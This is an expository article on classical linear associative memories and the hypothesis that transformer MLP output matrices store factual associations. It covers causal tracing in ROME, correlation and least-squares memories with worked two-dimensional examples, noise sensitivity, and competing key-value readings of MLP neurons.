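# Classical linear associative memories as a model of how transformer MLPs store facts

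## What does a transformer MLP compute, and what counts as storing a fact?

A linear associative memory is a matrix that stores many pairs of vectors. Multiplying it by the first vector of a pair gives approximately the second. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described such memories in 1972. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed that large language models also contain them. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and it can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" only because its weights, the numbers set by training, link the tower to the city. They proposed that this link is stored in one particular matrix of a network component called the MLP, and used the idea to rewrite single facts with a method they named Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

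### The MLP and its output matrix

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps for each token a vector of H numbers, the hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the model of 1.5 billion parameters on which Meng and colleagues ran most of their experiments. Every layer adds two vectors to each hidden state:

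h ← h + a + m

The attention part of the layer computes a by mixing in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) computes m separately at each token position, so only attention can move information between tokens. Because the layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the hidden state as a workspace in which information accumulates.

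The MLP itself is short:

m = W σ(W_fc x)

The input x is the token's hidden state after attention has added its output, rescaled by a normalization step. The first matrix, W_fc, turns the H numbers of x into D numbers. The function σ then acts on each of these numbers separately. In GPT-2, σ is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The output matrix W, called W_proj in the ROME paper, maps the D results back to H numbers, and it is the matrix the proposal is about. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector after each matrix, which the formula omits, as most papers do.

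In GPT-2 XL, H is 1,600 and D is 6,400, so each layer's output matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, a little over ten million entries. The 48 output matrices together make up nearly a third of the model's parameters. D is also four times H in the smaller GPT-2 models. For example, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives 768 and 3,072 for GPT-2 small.

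The D hidden activations form a vector k = σ(W_fc x). The MLP's output m = Wk is linear in k, so doubling k doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two activation vectors is the sum of their outputs. All of the MLP's nonlinearity is in how it computes k from x. Newer models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 instead compute k as the entry-by-entry product of two separate projections of x, one of them passed through a nonlinearity. These gated MLPs also end in a linear output matrix, as the formula in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) shows. *MuEdit* (2026) relies on this final linear step to apply the same key-and-value reading to them.

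### Facts as triples

A fact, in this work, has three parts: a subject (Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an attribute (Seattle), which Meng and colleagues call the object. To find out whether a model has the fact, an experimenter prompts it with the subject and relation and checks whether the continuation names the attribute. The triple has a direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

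How much a correct answer shows about a model's knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Under the most common definition, given in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), a model knows a fact if it answers the matching question correctly. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) uses a looser definition and counts a triple as known if at least one context elicits the right answer. A model could pass either test by memorizing one sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) therefore reserves the word "knowledge" for information that is independent of the form in which the model received it. Under this definition, knowing that Paris is the capital of France is different from memorizing the words "Paris is the capital of France".

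On their paper's web page, Meng and colleagues describe two measurements of this distinction. Suppose an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Generalization means that the model also reflects the change in its answers to differently worded questions, for instance by directing a traveller in Berlin to Rome to see the tower. Specificity means that the model still places other Paris sights in Paris.

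The claim that a model stores a fact is about its weights, so it goes beyond what any of these behavioural tests measure. If a matrix stores a fact, its entries supply the attribute when the subject appears, and a suitable change to those entries would change the answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact when the task format changes, which suggests that a fact need not be stored in a single place.

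### From "Needle" to "Seattle"

In GPT-2, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the last token of "Needle", the network has processed the whole name but none of "is in downtown", so the MLPs' output there would be exactly the same if the rest of the prompt were about the tower's height or its architect. The model produces its answer at "downtown", the last token of the prompt, by converting that token's final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. So if the MLPs at "Needle" do supply the city, they must supply it along with whatever else the model has about the Space Needle, and attention must later select the part relevant to the question.

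Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing to look for the places in the network that matter. They ran GPT-2 XL in three ways on each of 1,000 prompts that it completes correctly.

In the clean run the prompt goes in unaltered, and the experimenters record the internal vectors. The network gives the correct attribute an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of such vectors in general, and the average falls to 8.47%. The restored run is a corrupted run with one repair: at a chosen token and layer the experimenters put back the vector that they recorded in the clean run, and the network computes onward from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the repaired vector carried something that the noise had destroyed. The gain has a name, the indirect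 effect:

indirect effect = P(attribute, restored run) − P(attribute, corrupted run)

Its average over the 1,000 prompts can be compared with the total gap between clean and corrupted runs, which Meng and colleagues measured as 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring hidden states had large effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the gap. Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. At the subject's last token, the MLPs' average indirect effect peaked at 6.6%, against 1.6% for attention. At the prompt's last token, attention had the larger effect.

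The 6.6% peak comes from restoring the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers, centred on the 17th. Meng and colleagues used this window because restoring a single MLP's output had a negligible effect. In a second intervention, they again restored a hidden state at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states restored higher up mostly kept it. The MLPs in between evidently turn an early representation of the name into something that later layers can use. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such change.

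From this they hypothesized that an MLP in the middle layers receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes its memorized properties, which attention in the upper layers then copies to the end of the prompt. This hypothesis agreed with the view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that MLPs act as memories. The last token of the subject matters most only on average, though. In "Windows Media Player" the decisive token is "Windows", and the predicted location of Mitsubishi Electric depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric".

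### What later work made of the trace

Follow-up experiments on the 2022 result have been mixed, but papers now cite it as settled. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), for example, says that causal tracing has established it.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the subject's hidden state by converting it into a ranking of vocabulary words and counting how many of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. By the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, the share was close to half. Deleting the updates of ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject token cut the share by about 88%, while deleting those of attention cut it by less than 30%. This agrees with Meng and colleagues about the MLPs, but places much of their contribution in lower layers. Information about the relation then reaches the last token,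 where attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, extract the requested attribute. In 30.2% of the extractions they observed in GPT-2, a head's own weights encoded the link from subject to attribute, so at least some factual associations are stored outside the MLPs.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also criticized the tracing method, worrying that heavy noise puts the network in states it never met in training. They replaced the noise with a swap of subjects, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on 145 pairs of prompts. The MLP peak in GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. Restoring several layers together also inflated the peak. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects.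 Zhang and Nanda did not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model they found that the swap gave the sharper peak. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that putting clean vectors into a corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore an answer, not what is necessary for it.

It is unclear whether the pattern holds outside the GPT family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. GPT models and most Llama models showed the familiar early MLP site. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled from them, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. Further tests gave conflicting results. When Choe and colleagues held the most influential attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in its corrupted state, the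 indirect effect fell by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the corresponding MLP layer. When they deleted attention outputs, early attention looked important again. They trust the deletion test and conclude that Qwen models recall facts mainly through attention.

By contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces four models, including Qwen, and finds that the main early site in all four is the MLPs at the subject's last token, with early attention playing a secondary role in Qwen. Some of the four are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds the early peak in the MLPs of one such model, LLaDA-8B. The early MLP site therefore seems real and fairly general, though its sharpness depends on the method and the role of attention varies by model.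 Researchers separately dispute whether the traced layers are also the right ones to edit.

### The linear algebra and the notation

Causal tracing works on activations, so it doesn't show how the weights of those MLPs store what the MLPs add to the residual stream. The linear-memory model is an answer, and it uses only a few vector operations, all of which can be illustrated in two dimensions.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 1), it is aᵀb = 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length, so (0.6, 0.8) has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (3, 4) and (4, −3). A space of D dimensions can contain at most D nonzero vectors that are all orthogonal to each other, so a plane can contain at most two.

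The outer product goes the other way and makes a matrix out of two vectors. For v = (2, 3) and k = (0.6, 0.8), the outer product vkᵀ has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4): each entry of v times each entry of k. Multiplying this matrix by any vector q gives

(vkᵀ)q = v(kᵀq)

which is v scaled by the inner product of k and q. With q = k the result is v itself, (2, 3). With q = (1, 0) it is 0.6 times v, or (1.2, 1.8), and with q = (4, −3), which is orthogonal to k, it is zero.

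The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Every output of vkᵀ lies along the single direction v, so the matrix has rank one. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank two, since it returns every two-dimensional vector unchanged. A sum of N outer products has rank at most N, and a matrix's rank never exceeds the smaller of its two dimensions, so the output matrix of GPT-2 XL has rank at most 1,600.

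Covariance describes how the entries of many vectors vary together. Let the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (1, 1) be the columns of a matrix K. Then C = KKᵀ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The diagonal entries are sums of squares, 1 + 1 for the first coordinate and 0 + 1 for the second, and the off-diagonal 1 records that both coordinates are active together in k₂. Statisticians would subtract the mean first and divide by the number of vectors. Researchers who study these memories skip the subtraction, and Meng and colleagues call their C an uncentered covariance. Nobody knows all the keys that training stored in a real MLP, so they estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors. They collected these by running Wikipedia articles through the model and taking every token, including tokens outside subject names.

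The symbols keep these meanings throughout. Keys and values in this sense have no connection with the "keys" and "values" inside attention.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| H | width of the hidden state | 1,600 |
| D | number of hidden activations in the MLP | 6,400 |
| N | number of stored pairs | |
| k | key: the MLP's whole vector of hidden activations at the subject's last token | 6,400 |
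| v | value: the vector the memory should return for k, in the model the MLP's whole output at that token | 1,600 |
| W | output matrix | 1,600 × 6,400 |
| K | all N keys, side by side as columns | 6,400 × N |
| V | all N values, in the same order | 1,600 × N |
| C | key covariance, KKᵀ | 6,400 × 6,400 |

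## How does a matrix store pairs of vectors?

The outer product vkᵀ stores one key-value pair, and the sum of many such products stores many pairs in a matrix of the same size. Every product in the sum contributes to the output for every query, so the value for one key comes out mixed with portions of the other values. A correlation-matrix memory uses this sum without correcting for the mixing. A least-squares memory minimizes the mixing but takes more computation to build. Both date from the early 1970s, but the idea of storing associations in a grid of connections is about a decade older.

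### From the Lernmatrix to the papers of 1972

The Gradient's *Don’t Forget About Associative Memories* credits Karl Steinbuch with the first proposal for an associative memory in computer science, the Lernmatrix of 1961. It was a hardware design in which ferromagnetic circuits linked the lines of an input pattern to the lines of a classification. The device strengthened the links between lines that were active together.

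In the 1960s several researchers also suggested that the brain might store memories the way a hologram stores images, with each region of the plate holding information about the whole scene. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model. Willshaw later wrote that the group, at Edinburgh University, was particularly interested in designs that neural tissue could implement.

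The associative net is a grid of input lines and output lines with an on/off switch at every crossing. Storing a pair of patterns activates the lines of both and turns on the switch wherever an active input line crosses an active output line. Switches stay on as more pairs are stored. Recall activates only the input pattern. Each output line counts the signals that reach it through its switches and fires if the count equals the number of active input lines. The correct output lines always fire. A wrong line fires only if other pairs have turned on its switches at every active input line, which becomes common as the grid fills up.

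Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, worked out that the grid stores the most information when half its switches are on. A very large net then stores up to about 0.69 bits per switch. A net with a million lines on each side could hold about 1.5 billion pairs of patterns with 20 active lines each. If a quarter of the switches that should be on have failed, the net can still work, but it can store only about a tenth as many pairs, and each pattern needs roughly twice as many active lines.

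If each pattern is a vector of zeros and ones, the associative net's grid of switches is the sum of the outer products of all the pairs, with every nonzero entry replaced by 1. Willshaw also analysed linear relatives of the net, without this clipping or the threshold, and concluded that the models that perform well are nonlinear and store highly redundant patterns. The linear-memory model of an MLP has no threshold at the output, so it lacks one of the features that made the net efficient.

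Three papers published in 1972 described matrices that store the sum of products. One of them, Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced Steinbuch's matrix with one whose entries accumulate products of signals. Kohonen wanted a memory for associative search that would tolerate failed parts, and he explicitly did not address whether nervous systems use anything like it.

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, wanted to model the brain. He considered one group of neurons projecting to another and defined a memory trace as the whole pattern of activity over a group. Storing an association changed each connection by an amount proportional to the product of the activities at its two ends. He called the result an interactive memory because the traces share the same connections and interfere with each other. The model requires neurons to add their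 inputs linearly. His evidence for this included recordings in which nerve fibres fired in proportion to how deeply a probe pressed into a monkey's palm. He granted, however, that linearity is a safer assumption for small changes in activity than for large ones.

*Associatron* (Nakano, 1972) describes a memory device intended for machine intelligence. The device stores bit patterns and recalls a whole pattern from a part of it, less accurately when the part is small or the memory holds many patterns. Nakano simulated it on patterns of fewer than 180 bits and applied it to simple concept formation and game playing. Nakano and Nagumo had already built a 25-neuron trial version in hardware, described in *Information Processing Using a Model of Associative Memory* (1971).

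### Recall from a correlation matrix

In the notation of transformer MLPs, Kohonen's memory for N pairs is

W = c (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ) = cVKᵀ

with a constant c that sets the overall scale. Building it needs no search and no second look at old pairs, because a new pair just adds one more product to the entries. To recall the value of the r-th key, multiply:

Wk_r = c Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀk_r)

Each stored value appears in the answer, weighted by the inner product of its own key with the query. Separating the r-th term from the others gives

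Wk_r = c‖k_r‖² v_r + c Σ_{j≠r} (kⱼᵀk_r) vⱼ

The first term is the wanted value scaled by the squared length of its key, and the sum is the crosstalk. If all keys have the same length, setting c = 1/‖k‖² gives every wanted value the correct scale. If the keys are also mutually orthogonal, the crosstalk is zero and recall is perfect. Perfect recall of arbitrary values requires orthogonal keys, because a nonzero inner product between two keys adds a multiple of one key's value to the output for the other. At most D keys can be mutually orthogonal, so a correlation matrix can recall at most D arbitrary pairs exactly.

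For example, suppose the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, have the values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). With c = 1, the two outer products add up to the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying this matrix by k₁ gives (1, 0.6), which is v₁ plus 0.6v₂. The extra 0.6v₂ is crosstalk, and its weight is k₂ᵀk₁ = 0.6. Multiplying the matrix by k₂ gives (0.6, 1), which is v₂ with the same amount of crosstalk from v₁.

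Crosstalk can have either sign, so in a large memory some of it cancels. Anderson calculated that if the patterns are uncorrelated, equally strong, and have entries that average zero, the squared length of the crosstalk is on average about N/D times that of the correct value, where N is the number of stored pairs and D is the number of inputs to each output neuron. In a memory the size of GPT-2 XL's output matrix, 640 such pairs would produce crosstalk about a third as long as the correct value. Crosstalk would be larger if the keys resembled each other. Anderson also considered the easier task of recognizing whether a pattern has been stored. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is then larger by a factor equal to the number of output neurons, because the evidence adds up over all of them.

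He also gave a reason for using the product of activities as the learning rule. Suppose a neuron's connections should record a pattern so that the neuron responds as strongly as possible to that pattern and as little as possible to others. Among records of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as the pattern has the largest inner product with it, so the best record is a scaled copy of the pattern. This argument treats the other patterns as random noise. If their overlaps with the pattern are known, a different record does better, and the least-squares memory uses such a record.

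### Missing connections and partial keys

A matrix has one entry for every combination of input and output, so it quickly becomes large. Kohonen therefore considered keeping only a random fraction w of the entries. Suppose the memory holds one pair, whose key has D entries, all +1 or −1. The recalled value is then on average w times the correct one, with a relative standard deviation of √((1 − w)/(wD)). Since wD is the number of connections kept per output, about 100 connections per output are enough to keep this deviation below 10%, however long the key is. With a key of 10,000 entries and a value of 1,000, that is about 100,000 of the ten million entries.

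Storing more pairs adds noise, and sparse keys need more connections. If 80% of the key's entries are zero, each output needs 500 connections instead of 100. Sampling reduces the signal and the average crosstalk by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. Kohonen also found that a memory with a fixed number of connections could use them better by replacing those whose matrix entries are zero with new ones drawn at random. For a single pattern of zeros and ones, repeating this many times multiplies the relative noise by √(αβ), where α and β are the fractions of ones in the key and in the value. If a fifth of the entries are ones in both, the noise falls to a fifth of its original level.

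The same redundancy lets a memory respond to an incomplete key. When the unknown entries of k_r are set to zero, multiplying as before returns the wanted value weighted by the squared length of the known part, plus every other value weighted by the inner product of that part with its own key. Recall is therefore exact only if the known parts of the keys are orthogonal, which isn't guaranteed by the whole keys being orthogonal. For instance, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are orthogonal, but their first two entries are identical, so a memory given only those entries returns an equal mixture of both values.

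Kohonen's simulation tested this on an autoassociative memory, in which each pattern serves as its own value. The patterns were binary pictures of 140 elements. The memory had 4,000 entries instead of the 19,600 in a complete 140 × 140 matrix, and each entry joined two picture elements chosen at random. He superimposed two pictures in it. Keys that correlated strongly with a stored picture retrieved it, with some portions missing because the matrix was incomplete. A key that had little in common with either picture produced only minor crosstalk. He obtained clean pictures by displaying every output above 5.5 as a 1 and everything else as a 0, so the simulation shows recall of two stored pictures with the help of a threshold.

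Anderson also calculated the recognition signal for a query at an angle θ to the stored pattern. The signal is proportional to cos²θ, so it halves at 45°. In a space of many dimensions, almost no randomly chosen vector lies within 45° of a given one, so a large memory of this kind responds to queries close to a stored pattern but barely responds to nearly all others.

### The least-squares memory

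Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö (1981), in *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems*, describe how crosstalk led to a theoretical question: could some other matrix return arbitrary values exactly, without requiring orthogonal keys? Kohonen's group had published the answer by 1973. It comes from treating storage as an equation to solve. Exact recall of all N pairs means

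WK = V

If no W satisfies this, we can choose the W that minimizes the total squared recall error ‖WK − V‖², where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

To find the minimum, change W by a small matrix Δ. To first order, the error changes by twice the sum of the entry-by-entry products of WK − V with ΔK. Rearranging, this equals twice the sum of the entry-by-entry products of (WK − V)Kᵀ with Δ. At a minimum no choice of Δ may lower the error, so (WK − V)Kᵀ must be zero. This is the normal equation:

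WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The right-hand side is the correlation matrix with c = 1. The matrix KKᵀ on the left is the key covariance C. When C has an inverse, the solution is W = VKᵀC⁻¹, which is the correlation matrix corrected for the directions the keys share. In general the solution is W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

How the correction works is easiest to see when the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. Then K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ, and recall for a query q has three steps:

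1. Compute Kᵀq, the inner products of q with all N keys.
2. Multiply by (KᵀK)⁻¹, the inverse of the table of inner products between keys.
3. Use the resulting N numbers as weights for adding up the values.

A correlation matrix skips step 2 and uses the raw overlaps as weights. In the example, the query k₁ has overlaps of 1 and 0.6 with the two keys. Step 2 converts these into the weights 1 and 0, so the output is exactly the value stored with k₁. Using all the keys as queries gives V(KᵀK)⁻¹KᵀK = V, so the matrix returns every stored value exactly, even when the keys aren't orthogonal.

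For the two pairs above, the least-squares matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25):

| | Correlation matrix | Least-squares matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) |
| Output for k₁, should be (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Output for k₂, should be (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Length of each row | 1 | 1.25 |

Keys with D entries can include at most D linearly independent vectors, so D is again the limit for exact recall of arbitrary pairs. Counting equations gives the same limit, because each output of W has D adjustable weights and each stored pair imposes one equation on them. With more than D pairs and unrelated values, the equations generally have no exact solution. The limit does not depend on H, the length of the values. GPT-2 XL's output matrix could store 6,400 pairs exactly even though its rank is at most 1,600, because its values cannot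 span more than 1,600 dimensions. The advantage over the correlation matrix is that the keys need only be linearly independent, not orthogonal. D or fewer vectors picked at random are almost always linearly independent but rarely exactly orthogonal.

With fewer than D keys, C has no inverse and many matrices recall the stored pairs equally well, because adding any matrix that sends all the stored keys to zero doesn't change what is returned for those keys. The pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. This matrix returns zero for a query orthogonal to every stored key and a weighted sum of the stored values for any other query, even one that isn't a stored key.

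Now add a third pair to the example, k₃ = (0, 1) with the value v₃ = (1, 1). Three keys in a plane cannot be linearly independent, and in fact k₃ = 1.25k₂ − 0.75k₁. A linear memory that gets the first two pairs right must therefore answer k₃ with 1.25v₂ − 0.75v₁ = (−0.75, 1.25). Had that been the third value, the same matrix would have stored all three pairs. Since it is (1, 1), no matrix can. The least-squares solution has the rows (0.58, 0.44) and (0.06, 1.08), and spreads the damage over all three pairs:

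| Key | Value | Recalled | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.58, 0.06) | 0.18 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.70, 0.90) | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.44, 1.08) | 0.32 |

The errors sum to 1, the smallest total any matrix can achieve, but a small total error doesn't guarantee useful answers. The vector recalled for k₂ is closer to v₃ than to v₂, and the vector recalled for k₃ is closer to v₂ than to v₃, so picking the closest stored value would swap the two. In larger spaces, approximate recall tolerates larger errors, and a memory that only has to come closer to the right value than to any other can hold a different number of pairs than one that must recall each value exactly.

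Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö point out that a good approximate solution may exist even for infinitely many pairs, if the keys fall into a few clusters and the keys in each cluster have similar values. In their example, the keys were photographs of ten people, taken from five angles each, and the value for each person was a vector with a single 1 in that person's position. When they presented a photograph from a new angle, the largest entry of the output identified the right person.

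Changing the keys before they reach the matrix can also reduce crosstalk. Kohonen and his co-authors noted that lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring neurons suppress each other, makes typical pictures more nearly orthogonal. Kohonen had already observed that patterns with many zeros are usually nearly orthogonal. When the keys are nearly orthogonal, the plain sum of products works well enough. Kohonen and his co-authors also cautioned that linearity was only a first approximation in these models.

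### Reaching the optimum step by step

Solving the normal equation requires all the pairs at once, which makes it an unlikely account of how a brain or any other learning system acquires its memories. Kohonen (1974), in *An Adaptive Associative Memory Principle*, showed that adaptive processes related to the gradient method can form the same optimal memory. Gradient methods improve a matrix by repeatedly changing it a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a single pair, the simplest rule of this family is

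W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. It differs from the correlation rule in one respect: the outer product contains the error v − Wk in place of the value v. The memory learns only what it does not yet return.

Applied to the two-pair example with η = 1 and starting from W = 0, the rule first stores v₁k₁ᵀ, just as the correlation matrix does. For k₂ this matrix returns (0.6, 0), so the error is (−0.6, 1). After the update, k₂ returns exactly (0, 1), but the output for k₁ has changed from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.6). A second pass corrects the output for k₁, then changes it by a smaller amount when it updates on k₂, leaving (0.87, 0.22). Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the inner product between the keys, and the matrix converges to the least-squares solution. Each update has rank one, as do the edits that ROME makes to a trained model. With more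 pairs than the matrix can store exactly, a constant η keeps W from settling, so η has to shrink over time.

If every step instead uses all the pairs together, the rule becomes W ← W + η(V − WK)Kᵀ. Starting from W = 0, the first step produces ηVKᵀ, a correlation matrix, and later steps gradually remove the crosstalk. This agrees with Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö's series expansion for the autoassociative case, where the correlation matrix is the zeroth-order approximation to the optimal matrix. A partly trained linear memory therefore lies between the correlation matrix and the optimal one.

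### Exact recall and noisy queries

The least-squares matrix recalls exactly from clean keys, but its larger entries make it more sensitive to noise. Suppose a query is a stored key plus random noise with standard deviation s in each entry. The noise in each output entry then has standard deviation s times the length of the corresponding row of W. In the two-pair example, the rows have length 1 in the correlation matrix and 1.25 in the least-squares matrix, so the least-squares matrix produces 25% more output noise.

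The least-squares matrix amplifies noise more as the keys get closer. For two keys of length 1 at an angle θ, with the same two values, its rows have length 1/sin θ, which is 1.25 at an inner product of 0.6 and about 3.6 at 0.96. To return two quite different values for nearly identical keys, the matrix must respond strongly to the small difference between them, and noise can easily look like that difference. Even so, the least-squares matrix has the smaller expected error as long as s is below sin θ/√2. At an inner product of 0.6, this threshold is 0.57, over half the length of the key, and at 0.96 it is 0.2.

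With many keys, the sensitivity depends on how close N is to D. If the keys are random with about unit length and the values are orthogonal to each other, the squared length of the rows averages about 1/(1 − N/D). The memory therefore doubles the variance of the noise when N is half of D, and multiplies it by ten when N is 90% of D. When N is close to D, exact recall is still possible in principle, but a very small disturbance of a query can cause an error larger than the answer.

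The best-known demonstrations of noise tolerance from this period used memories that do not amplify noise. Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö stored 100 pictures of faces in a least-squares memory and reconstructed them, at least approximately, from incomplete or noisy versions. The memory was autoassociative, meaning that the values were the pictures themselves, so W = KK⁺. This matrix projects a query onto the space that the stored pictures span, and a projection never makes a vector longer. It leaves the stored pictures unchanged and removes most random noise, because most of that noise lies outside this space. In another of their experiments, with 21 stored patterns of 3,128 points each, the projection would reduce random noise to about 8% of its length. When the values are unrelated to the keys, this protection disappears, and how much the matrix amplifies noise depends on the spacing of the keys.

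It is possible to trade some exactness for robustness by minimizing the error expected from noisy queries. The noise adds Ns² times the sum of the squared entries of W to the total error, and the normal equation becomes

W(C + Ns²I) = VKᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Statisticians know this as ridge regression. As s approaches zero, the solution approaches the least-squares memory. When s is very large, the identity term outweighs C and W becomes a scaled-down correlation matrix. In the two-pair example with s = 0.5, the expected squared error per query is 0.86 for the correlation matrix, 0.78 for the least-squares matrix and 0.40 for the compromise. The compromise gets there by answering cautiously: for a clean k₁ it returns about (0.60, 0.16), a shortened version of the right value with some crosstalk left in.

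## What does the linear-memory model claim about a trained MLP?

Kohonen and Anderson built a matrix from a list of key-value pairs. With a trained MLP we have the matrix but not the list, so anyone who calls its output matrix W a linear associative memory has to say what the keys and values are and how W relates to them. Meng and colleagues adapted their answer from work on image generators. It differs from an older interpretation, in which each neuron holds its own memory.

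### From image generators to GPT

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, wanted to change the rules by which a trained network draws images, without training it on new images. For example, they changed one layer of a generator that draws churches so that trees grew out of the towers in every image. Their tool also let a user copy a rider's helmet onto one horse's head and mark a few other horses' heads. The edited generator then drew hats on horses in general.

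Bau and colleagues worked out the change by treating the layer as a memory. The layer was convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every location of a grid. In their example, the layer turns the 512 numbers at each input location into a 3 × 3 patch of output with 256 numbers per location, or 2,304 in all. Its weights therefore fit into a 2,304 × 512 matrix. The key is the vector at one input location, and the value is the patch it produces. They observed that one key matches similar places in many images, and that a value displayed on its own shows a small arrangement of shapes.

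They then treated the trained weights W as Kohonen's least-squares memory for some unknown list of pairs. They looked for a new matrix that returns a chosen value for one key and otherwise still recalls the old pairs with the smallest total squared error. The equation for this matrix contains VKᵀ, where K holds the stored keys and V their unknown values. If W is the least-squares memory for these pairs, it satisfies the normal equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, so WKKᵀ can replace VKᵀ. The only unknown left is the key covariance C = KKᵀ, which researchers can estimate by running the network.

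*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to networks that label images. One edit made a classifier treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones, so that it would still recognize a car with them. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still describes a layer in this way and solves the same kind of least-squares problem to edit it.

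Meng and colleagues applied the idea to GPT models. In the image generator, nonlinear steps followed the matrix multiplication, so Bau and colleagues had to find part of each edit by numerical search. In an MLP, the nonlinear function comes before W, so the edit has an exact formula when the hidden activations are the key. In *Factual Association*, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) describe linear associative memory as a foundation for much of the research on how language models recall facts.

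### One neuron or the whole activation vector

The idea that an MLP is a key-value memory is older than ROME. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the possibility. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* worked it out with one memory per neuron, that is, per entry of the hidden activation vector. Neuron i has a row of W_fc, which serves as its key, and a column wᵢ of W, which serves as its value. The inner product of the row with the input x, passed through the nonlinearity, gives the activation kᵢ, and the output is the sum of the columns weighted by these activations:

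Wk = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k_D w_D

In the linear-memory model, the key is instead the whole vector k. For GPT-2 XL, the two readings compare as follows:

| | One memory per neuron | Linear-memory model |
|---|---|---|
| Key | one row of W_fc (1,600 numbers) | all hidden activations at the subject's last token (6,400 numbers) |
| Value | one column of W (1,600 numbers) | the MLP's whole output at that token (1,600 numbers) |
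| Memories per layer | 6,400 | not fixed by the architecture |
| Weights that hold one memory | 3,200, used by no other memory | all 10.24 million entries of W, shared with every other memory |

Papers don't use the word "key" consistently. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also writes the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, but calls the activations the keys.

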